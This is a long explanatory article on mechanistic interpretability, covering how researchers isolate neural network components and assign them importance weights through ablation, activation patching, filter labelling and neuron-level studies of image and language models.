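# Isolating the parts of a neural network by function and weighting them to explain its decisions

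## Components, interventions and importance weights

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses a long series of simple calculations to turn an input, such as a photograph or the opening of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The numbers that govern these calculations, called parameters, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Engineers can therefore read every number in a finished network and still be unable to explain why it labelled a particular photograph "kitchen". Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside these networks. A common approach is to divide a network into parts, find out what each part does, and give each a number for how much it contributed to a decision. How well these numbers explain what caused the decision depends a good deal on how researchers obtain them.

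### The parts of a network

A network is a chain of layers, each of which processes numbers from earlier layers. The smallest working part is usually the neuron, one unit in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output). A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a parameter, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The output is a single number, the neuron's activation. In image networks, many neurons share one small set of parameters, called a convolution filter, which slides across the picture and responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs.

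*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. This makes neurons awkward units of analysis, so researchers often train a second model to find directions in the network's activity that each correspond more closely to one concept. A direction is a particular mixture of many neurons' activations. Researchers then analyze these directions, called learned features, instead of neurons. A "component" is any part that a researcher treats as one piece, whether a neuron, a filter, a learned feature or a connection between two parts.

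### The running sum in a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which add another kind of component, the attention head. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each. An attention head copies information from the lists of earlier tokens into the current token's list. Neurons then process each token's list separately.

Heads and neurons do not overwrite the list. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this the starting point for taking transformers apart. They call the list the residual stream, and at any depth it is simply the token's original entry plus everything that earlier layers have written:

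$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the original entry, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $m_k$ is what its neurons add. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer run independently and add their results separately, so $a_k$ is a sum over heads. Each neuron's activation scales a fixed list of numbers, and $m_k$ is the sum of these scaled lists plus a constant.

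At the last position the model converts the running sum into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. The conversion is almost linear, so the score splits up as the sum does. Take a model that has to complete "The Colosseum is in", and subtract the logit for "Paris" from the logit for "Rome". This logit difference is

$$\text{LD} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(h_0\cdot d + \sum_k a_k\cdot d + \sum_k m_k\cdot d\Big)$$

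where $d$ is the direction in the running sum that favours "Rome" over "Paris", and $\sigma$ is a normalising factor that depends on the overall size of the sum. Each component has its own term, which makes it natural to ask what each one contributed.

The formula explains less than it appears to, because its terms add up but are not independent. The output of a head in layer 10 depends on the outputs of other components in layers 1 to 9, and $\sigma$ depends on all the terms at once.

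### Isolating and weighting

Explaining a decision through components takes two separate steps. The first, isolating, means choosing the parts and establishing what each one does. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for "blue", whose activation would be high on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Raising or lowering the activation would shift the model's output towards or away from blue things.

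The second step, weighting, assigns an importance weight to each part. Importance weights are different from the parameters set by training, which engineers often also call "weights". A researcher computes importance weights after training, from measurements on the trained network.

Researchers can identify what a component does without knowing how much it matters to a decision, and vice versa. They may know exactly what an attention head copies but not whether the copying affected a given answer. Conversely, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found late layers of neurons in a language model that tend to lower the score of whichever answer is leading. The contribution of these layers is measurable and often negative, but they may have no clear meaning in terms of the text because they respond to the model's intermediate results.

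### Ablation and activation patching

The usual way to compute a weight is to interfere with the component and see what changes. Ablation removes a component's influence by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation with its output on another input.

Activation patching is the more general technique of running a network on one input while giving chosen components the values they had on another. Resample ablation is the version of it that aims to break a behaviour. Barez and colleagues cover all of these with one formula, here in slightly shortened notation:

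$$w_S(x) = M(x) - M(x \mid S \leftarrow \tilde{h})$$

$M$ is a measure of the output, such as the logit difference, $S$ is the component or group of components, and $\tilde{h}$ is the replacement value. The rest of the computation runs as normal. The weight is positive if the component helped produce the answer and negative if it worked against it.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome", and "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris". The numbers that follow are invented. On the Colosseum prompt, the model gives "Rome" a logit of 14 and "Paris" a logit of 10, a difference of 4. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the logits are 9 and 12, a difference of −3. A researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces one attention head's output with its output from the Eiffel Tower prompt. "Rome" falls to 12.5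 and "Paris" rises to 11, so the difference is 1.5. The head's importance weight is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, or about 36 per cent of the 7 points that separate the two prompts.

The probability of "Rome" is easier to grasp than the logit difference, but it can make equal contributions look unequal. If these were the only two possible answers, the patch would lower that probability from 98 to 82 per cent. A second component that took another 2.5 points off the logit difference would lower it from 82 to 27 per cent. The two contributions are equal in logits but appear as 16 and 55 percentage points, purely because of the order in which the researcher removed the components. This is the main reason why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends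 it, partly because it can detect components with a negative effect. However, a patch can change the logit difference by damaging one answer without helping the other, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

### Direct and total effects, local and global weights

The weight of 2.5 in the example is a total effect, because the researcher changed the head and let the change affect the rest of the network. A direct effect counts only the change in the component's own term in the running sum, with all other components held at their original values. If the swap changed the head's own term by 1.0, the other 1.5 came from later components, whose terms changed because their input includes the head's output.

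McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that, for most prompts and layers, the direct effect on a language model's top answer was larger than the total effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a component also affects everything that depends on it. The researchers tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They measured each layer's direct effect, then ablated the layer with values from 15 other prompts and measured the total effect. The two measures correlated poorly except in late layers.

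This happened because later components compensated when the researchers ablated an attention layer. A later attention layer increased its contribution, and the neurons that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. A small total effect may therefore reflect redundancy, where several components can do the same job, rather than a component that was idle in the intact network. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility for the answer lies with the layer that did the work or the parts that would have compensated for its loss.

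Weights also differ in scope. A local weight measures a component's effect on one output for one input, like the head's 2.5 for "The Colosseum is in". A global weight measures its effect on performance across a whole dataset, and researchers often obtain it by averaging local weights. Averaging reduces the noise from single examples, but it can also hide effects that cancel out. A component that adds 3 to the right answer's score on half the inputs and subtracts 3 on the other half has a global weight of zero. Researchers need the local weight to explain a particular decision, and both the average and the spread of many local weights to learn what a component does in general.

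### Why the replacement value matters

Every weight compares the component's original activity with the replacement the researcher chose, so a different replacement gives a different weight, sometimes with the opposite sign.

Setting an activation to zero is the crudest choice. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and that the mean is only slightly more principled. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports a case from the small language model Pythia-160M in which one head in the last attention layer directly favoured the correct answer, yet setting it to zero could increase the logit difference. No later component in that model could have compensated, so only the normalising factor $\sigma$ could change. Without the head, the model scaled up everything that remained. Someone who took the ablation at face value would therefore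 conclude that a helpful head was harmful.

Taking replacement values from a well-chosen second prompt avoids much of this and makes the question more exact. A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" has to register that the text is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component can disrupt all of this at once. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the choice of second prompt determines which of these functions patching isolates. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that track the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark. This method can't detect components that handle what the two prompts share. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that distinguish the two politicians but miss any that determine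 that the answer should be a country.

An intervention can combine activation values that each occur on ordinary inputs into a combination that never occurs on them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric proof. Suppose that on ordinary inputs the activations of two neurons always fall within a circle of radius $r$ centred on the origin. One input produces the activations $(r, 0)$, and another produces $(0, r)$. Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the circle, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from its centre. Grant and colleagues also measured three widely used intervention methods and found this kind of drift in all of them.

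Such drift is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the direction in which the activity has moved. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious when it switches on pathways that are dormant in normal use. The patched network can then give exactly the output the researcher predicted, but by a route the intact network does not take. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) stresses that this is hard to catch, because in a real network nobody knows beforehand which interventions succeed for the right reason. Patching between closely matched prompts is still the better default, since it tends to disturb the network less than replacing activity with zeros or averages. But a successful patch is evidence about the normal mechanism only if the patched state is close enough to a normal one.

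### Necessary and sufficient components

Patching can test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, depending on the direction. The test for necessity puts the component's values from the other prompt into a run that gives the right answer, to see whether the behaviour breaks. The test for sufficiency puts the component's values from the correct run into a run on the other prompt, to see whether restoring that component alone brings the behaviour back.

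Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". Corrupting either component's output on this prompt removes the answer, so both are necessary. To test sufficiency, the researcher runs the network on random words and restores one component's output from the "Nobel Peace" run. Restoring the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output does, because it already contains the result of all the earlier work, including the head's. A researcher who ran only the sufficiency test would therefore find the neuron but miss the head.

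When two components can each do the job alone, removing just one changes nothing, so a removal test misses both, even though restoring either one is enough.

A circuit is a small set of components and their connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. It is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher replaces everything outside it. Completeness measures necessity and faithfulness measures sufficiency, each with its own formula. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

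### An older strategy, and an idea of cause

Biologists have long explained organisms by working out which organ or cell does what. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that complex AI systems need the same treatment. Isolating components combines two steps, which they name with terms from earlier philosophy of science. Decomposition breaks a phenomenon into the smaller functions that make it up, and localisation assigns one of those functions to a particular part of the system.

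The strategy assumes that the system divides into parts with different jobs, which may not be true of a trained network. Kästner and Crook reply that decomposability is a matter of degree, that the relevant parts need not be single neurons, and that we can find out how far a given network decomposes only by trying. They also set a high standard for success, which is a "holistic" explanation that captures the model's entire functional organisation. A method counts as global if it gives some information about the whole model, but even an accurate list of global weights falls well short of this standard.

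Weighting draws on a second tradition, the interventionist account of causation, which holds that one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. The change must affect the outcome only through the thing changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer. Air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so needle and storm go together, but setting the needle by hand does not affect the weather. The size of a causal effect is the difference between the outcomes under two settings of the cause, with the background held fixed. The formula for an importance weight has the same form, with the input and the rest of the network as the background.

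Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. As McGrath and colleagues observe, the researcher knows the complete causal structure, can intervene as often as needed and can read every value, none of which is true of a brain or an economy. However, the millions of quantities involved have no obvious meaning.

### Four demands on a full explanation

An importance weight from a sound experiment measures the causal effect of a specific swap on the output against a specific background, but a full causal explanation of a decision requires more than that.

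An importance weight should predict the effects of changes that were not used to compute it. The head in the Colosseum example got its weight of 2.5 from a single swap. If the head carries the identity of the landmark, then patching in its output for the Brandenburg Gate should favour "Berlin", and scaling up its normal output, which is called steering, should strengthen "Rome". The weight of 2.5 guarantees neither result, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching supports conclusions only about the kinds of prompt used in it.

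An explanation also has to describe how the parts combine. In the "Nobel Peace" network, spoiling either the head or the neuron destroys the answer. If spoiling either one lowers the answer's score by 4 points, each gets a weight of 4, but spoiling both also lowers the score by 4, not 8. Adding the weights therefore overstates the combined effect, even though each weight is correct individually. Kästner and Crook describe a demanding test of combination, which they call recomposition. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves through a circuit of about 50,000 parameters across five layers. One of the team then used that account to set the parameters of a new curve detector by hand, and its responses closely resembled those of the original.

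An explanation of a network's decisions should cover its mistakes as well as its correct answers. The image model CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on the apple. Identifying the label as the important part of the picture does not explain why the writing determined the classification and the fruit did not. Researchers found the explanation in neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. The same neurons contribute to correct classifications, but an account based only on those could easily have missed what the neurons do. Barez and colleagues complain that published work often reports carefully selected examples and leaves out the failures.

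The evidence should also exclude rival accounts that fit equally well, a property called identifiability. Olah and colleagues had to consider whether their supposed curve detectors might respond to a limited set of curved objects rather than to curves as such. They tested the neurons on artificial curves and found that changes of colour and fill made no difference, which counted against this alternative. Observation alone often cannot distinguish between rival accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two sets of equations that imply exactly the same correlations among three quantities, although the second quantity affects the third in only one of them. Only an intervention on the second quantity can show which set is correct. Such interventions are easy to perform in a neural network, but the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe mean that even a successful one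 can leave two accounts consistent with the evidence.

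## Single units in a scene classifier and in a language model

The easiest thing to learn about a component is what makes it active. A researcher shows an image network thousands of photographs, notes which ones activate a given filter, and labels the filter "snow". The label describes what the filter responds to, but not what the rest of the network does with its output. Researchers have disagreed for years about how much we can learn about a component's role in the network from what activates it. They argued about this for image classifiers from 2018, and a very similar argument began over language models in late 2026.

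### Matching filters to visual concepts

The best-known procedure for labelling filters is Network Dissection, introduced in 2017. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied it to VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" and "airfield". Most of their results concern the last of the network's 13 convolutional layers, which has 512 filters.

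A filter has a separate activation at every position in the picture. Bau and colleagues counted a filter as "on" wherever its activation was in the top 1 per cent of all its activations, taken over every position in every image. A second network, trained to outline things in pictures, marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared. These included objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. The match between filter $u$ and concept $c$ is then their intersection over union:

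$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P(u \text{ is on and } c \text{ is present})}{P(u \text{ is on or } c \text{ is present})}$$

Both probabilities are calculated over all positions in a set of images the network was not trained on. The score is 1 if the filter is on exactly where the concept appears and 0 if the two never overlap. Suppose there are 10,000 positions, the filter is on at 100 of them, snow covers 300, and 80 are in both groups. The union is 100 + 300 − 80 = 320 positions, so the score is 80/320 = 0.25. Each filter is labeled with its best-scoring concept, and Bau and colleagues ignored matches below 0.04 when they counted concepts.

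The 1 per cent rule puts a ceiling on the score, so that cut-off is less lenient than it looks. If a concept covers 10 per cent of all positions, a filter that is on at only 1 per cent of them cannot score above 0.1, even if it never fires outside the concept. Filter 150 scored 0.09 for "airplane". Yet when Bau and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled photographs, a simple threshold on its activation told airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. The scene network had been trained without an "airplane" label, only on categories such as "hangar" and "runway", in which airplanes often appear.

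In the last convolutional layer, the filters matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several filters sometimes matched the same concept. Detectors for whole objects were most common in this layer, while detectors for parts were most common two layers earlier, which fits the idea that the network builds objects out of parts.

The procedure has two built-in limits. It can only choose labels from the list, so a filter that tracks something not on the list gets the nearest available word. It also scores labels using only the 1 per cent of positions where the filter activates most strongly.

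### Switching filters off

To find out what the filters contribute, Bau and colleagues set their outputs to zero without retraining or otherwise changing the network. They then measured how accurately the network could tell each scene class from all the others, on a balanced test where chance is 50 per cent. For each class, they ranked the 512 filters by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training images. They then removed filters in groups according to this ranking and measured the effect on new images, so that a filter could not look important merely because it had ranked high by chance.

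The four filters that mattered most for the class "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Filters left in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

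Four of the 512 filters account for 17.4 of the 31.4 points by which the network beats chance at recognising ski resorts, or 55 per cent. Without the top 20 filters, it can hardly recognise a ski resort, though it classifies other scenes almost as well as before. Across the 365 classes, removing each class's own top 20 filters lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

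So a small group of filters is close to both necessary and sufficient for recognising a class, though the evidence for necessity is better. Silencing the other 492 filters puts the network in a state that no photograph would produce, and its accuracy over all classes collapses. The 77.7 per cent figure measures what the 20 filters can do alone, which may differ from what they do when the others are active.

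Bau and colleagues also studied a network that generates pictures, where it is easy to see whether a filter's label predicts its effect. Switching off 20 "tree" filters in a generator of church scenes removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 "door" filters added doors, but only where a door made sense, such as in place of a window, and not in the sky or on a tree. The label correctly predicted the kind of effect, but the rest of the network determined whether the effect occurred.

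### Selectivity and importance

If labels are a good guide to function, then the filters with the clearest preferences should presumably matter most. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this and found otherwise. They measured class selectivity, which compares a filter's average activation on one class, $\mu_k$, with its average on all other classes, $\mu_{-k}$:

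$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_k - \mu_{-k}}{\mu_k + \mu_{-k}}$$

A filter's selectivity, measured for the class it prefers, is 0 if the filter responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A filter that averages 3 on ski resorts and 1 on other scenes has a selectivity of 0.5. Morcos and colleagues compared filters' selectivity with their importance to the network's output. In early layers, more selective filters tended to matter less, and in later layers there was no relationship. They suggested that selectivity might even be harmful.

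Zhou, Sun and colleagues, a group that included Bau, replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed the result for overall accuracy, then measured accuracy on each class. When they removed a filter that responded to beds from AlexNet, a smaller scene classifier, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a filter for waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points.

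The disagreement arises because overall accuracy averages over all classes. With 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Weighting filters by their effect on overall accuracy therefore always gives a tiny weight to a filter that matters for only one class. Zhou and colleagues found that, for more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A filter's selectivity was a poor predictor of the drop in overall accuracy but a good predictor of the largest drop in any one class.

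Chance would not explain why the classes that lost the most accuracy after a filter was removed so often matched what the filter responded to. Selecting the largest of 365 drops does make chance results more likely, however, because each class had only 200 test images. The few classes that improved slightly after a removal had no evident connection to the filter.

Leavitt and Morcos pointed out in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that removing filters from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective filters. So they trained networks with an extra term in the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity, and one parameter set how strongly. Facebook AI's plain-language account of the work (2020) reports that reducing selectivity had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it, while increasing it did significant harm. Less selective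 networks were also less affected by blur and noise, but they were easier to fool with deliberately manipulated images.

Facebook AI compares selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but does not propel it. The comparison works for networks in general, since a network can evidently recognise cats without cat neurons. It works less well for explaining the decisions of a particular network that has selective units. Blocking the output of AlexNet's bed filter makes the network much worse at recognising bedrooms, so AlexNet relies on that filter, even if engineers could have built a network that didn't.

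*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) presents these experiments as a safeguard against the intuitive appeal of single neurons. That warning still applies after the reply by Zhou and colleagues. A clear label is a reason to test a filter on the classes it seems relevant to, but the test may still fail. Leavitt and Morcos also mention the opposite error, which is to miss a real effect. One study found selectivity mildly helpful when it removed many units together, which suggests that redundancy had hidden the effect when researchers removed units one at a time.

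### From activations to contributions

Labels and selectivity both start from activations and bring in the output later. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, build the output into the measurement from the start. Their method, CODEC, gives each hidden unit a contribution, which combines how active the unit is with how strongly the output responds to it. The simplest version multiplies the two:

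$$C_j = h_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

Here $h_j$ is the unit's activation, $y$ is the score of the network's top answer, and the last factor is the rate at which $y$ changes as $h_j$ rises. A unit with activation 5 contributes nothing if its rate is 0 and −5 if its rate is −1, while a unit with activation 1 and a rate of 2 contributes 2. This product is noisy, so Melander and colleagues mostly use Integrated Gradients, which averages the rate over a series of steps from a baseline to the actual input. The resulting contributions add up to the score.

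They applied this to ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 photographs, and summed each filter's contributions over all positions. In every layer they examined, fewer filters had large contributions than had large activations. Some very active filters counted against the network's answer. Activations alone can't show this, because they are never negative in this kind of network. In early layers, filters that contributed strongly in favour of an answer at some positions also tended to contribute strongly against it at others. This link weakened in deeper layers.

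Melander and colleagues looked for groups of filters that contribute together. They trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each photograph's list of contributions from a few recurring patterns, which they call modes. It was trained without class labels, but its modes matched classes better than single filters did, and better than modes found in the same way from activations. For the class "black widow", a spider, they removed the 2 per cent of filters with the most weight in the two best-matching modes. Accuracy fell greatly on black widows but hardly changed on other classes. When they kept only the top filters, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across the 1,000 classes, eliminating the network's ability to recognise a class took the removal of fewer filters when they were chosen using contribution modes than when they were chosen using activation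 modes.

This is good evidence that contributions are a better guide to importance than activations are. Contributions are estimates calculated from slopes, though, and only the removals test whether those estimates are right. They also explain the top answer's score rather than its lead over a rival, so a filter that raises every score equally still gets a positive contribution. The modes use only positive contributions, which leaves out the filters that lowered the top answer's score. When Melander and colleagues tried the method on a vision transformer, removals guided by contributions again worked better than those guided by activations, but less well than in ResNet-50.

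### The case for neurons in language models

Most researchers who study language models switched from single neurons to learned features years ago. The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for several concepts. If that is right, a neuron's mixture of concepts is close to arbitrary.

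In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He re-examined InceptionV1, the image classifier in which he and Chris Olah had found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses the combination. He also retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable in the original network, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new one. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of unrelated ones.

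For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in such models can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He thinks much of what looks like a mixture is one concept that has expanded to include its neighbours. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

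Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single job. The second choice matters a good deal, because someone who saw only the finished neuron might well list "iy" and "do it yourself" as two unrelated concepts. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a partly similar view from theory. She expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, where it is more needed, but not in the neurons, because having it everywhere would create too much interference.

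Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small groups of neurons, called experts. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer for each token and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

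They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does, and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the second model simulated the neuron's activation token by token. Where the neuron fires strongly, the simulated values undid 73 per cent of the restorable damage caused by ablating it.

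This last test improves on Network Dissection in one respect. When Bau and colleagues switched off the snow filter, they removed everything it did, including any responses to things other than snow, so the damage did not necessarily come from losing snow detection alone. The simulation test restores only the activity that the description predicts, so the 73 per cent measures how much of the neuron's effect the description captures. The description misses the remaining 27 per cent, and the test does not cover weak activations.

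### How many neurons a model needs

The 2.9 per cent figure comes from one model and one way of counting. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a study of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The researchers allowed loss to rise by 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many.

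| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also questions the original figure. Goodfire left untouched a "shared expert" that processes every token. Once the count includes it, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before the neurons saw them. The researchers have not yet checked whether this applies to the model that Goodfire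 tested.

The rising count is consistent with Cammarata's finding that neurons in image models become more specialised as the network grows. If the same is true of language models, a larger model should use more neurons on each token, each with a narrower job. The counts may also be too high, because the rule keeps the most active neurons rather than those that contribute most, and the work on ResNet-50 shows how much the two can differ. Even so, the count matters for anyone who hopes to explain a decision by listing neurons, because nobody can read a list of 286,000, even if every entry has a clear label.

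The number is far smaller for a narrow behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are" after subjects such as "the parents". About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They have also traced neurons for a question about the state that contains Dallas, discussed later. The two counts differ so much partly because the tests were different. Arora and colleagues replaced all other neurons with their average values instead of zero and measured only the logit difference between two verb forms. Neurons that establish that the text is English, or that a verb should come next, can stay at their averages without affecting that difference. The 286,000 neurons have to help predict whatever token comes next in ordinary text.

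An average rise in loss can also hide serious failures, just as overall accuracy hid the damage to "youth hostel". A rise of 2.9 per cent might be spread evenly or fall mainly on a few rare kinds of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a related point about Goodfire's choice of texts. People want to understand these models largely to anticipate their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and the post suggests testing the neurons on nonsense, on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safety training.

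### Reading neurons by what they write

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) labelled neurons by their output instead of their input. A neuron's output is the fixed list of numbers it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, although its inputs look like an arbitrary mixture. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not include the name.

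In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output would mean roughly the same thing in most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these were generally related to the fact. So even when every neuron can be interpreted, there may be no single neuron responsible for the answer. The same problem arises in attempts to edit facts.

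The 1 per cent figure concerns what a neuron adds on a single occasion, and a neuron could pass this test while adding different things on different occasions. However, only the single occasion matters when explaining one decision. The output label is also limited, because it describes what the neuron adds but not whether later components use it. A neuron can add "John" to the running sum without affecting the answer if another candidate scores much higher.

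In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used such neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output list to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Successful steering shows that a neuron's output can push the model in a certain direction, but not that the neuron was doing so when the model made a particular decision by itself.

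### From a label to one decision

A feature's label does not always show whether the feature causes an answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a model that answers "Green" to a question about the colour of grass. Two learned features are active on the same token of the question. Both respond to text about green and directly favour words for green, but inhibiting the first changes nothing, while inhibiting the second changes the answer to "Red".

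The two features differ in which later features they connect to. The first leads to features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on web pages, while the second leads to features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The researchers therefore tested the model by asking for the hex value of green, and found that inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. The feature's label had been accurate but too coarse to show which questions the feature mattered for.

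The team then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most activated each feature, the model scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature favours brought the score to 0.446, and adding the downstream connections as well brought it to 0.355, which is still far from 0. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers chose them because the labels looked alike, so labels will work better in easier cases.

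Suppose that VGG-16, the scene classifier, labels a photograph "ski resort" and that its snow filter is active on the slope. The published accuracy figures describe hundreds of pictures, so they don't show what happened in this one. For that, a researcher would need the filter's local weight, found by setting the filter to zero on this photograph and comparing the scores for "ski resort" and a rival such as "mountain". If the weight is 2 points, the filter's "snow" label makes it likely that snow was the reason. To confirm this, the researcher would have to change the picture, for instance by recolouring the slope, because the filter might have responded to a white tent.

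Even then, the 2 points are a total effect and do not describe the steps between the filter and the final score. The researcher also cannot simply add them to the figures for mountains, houses and trees, because snow and mountains tend to appear together and either filter may partly make up for the loss of the other. Bau and colleagues ranked filters by removing them one at a time, then measured the damage from removing four together. "Ski resort" lost 17.4 points when all four were removed, and the experiment does not show how much of that loss was due to each filter.

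## Crediting the filters of an image classifier when many are removed at once

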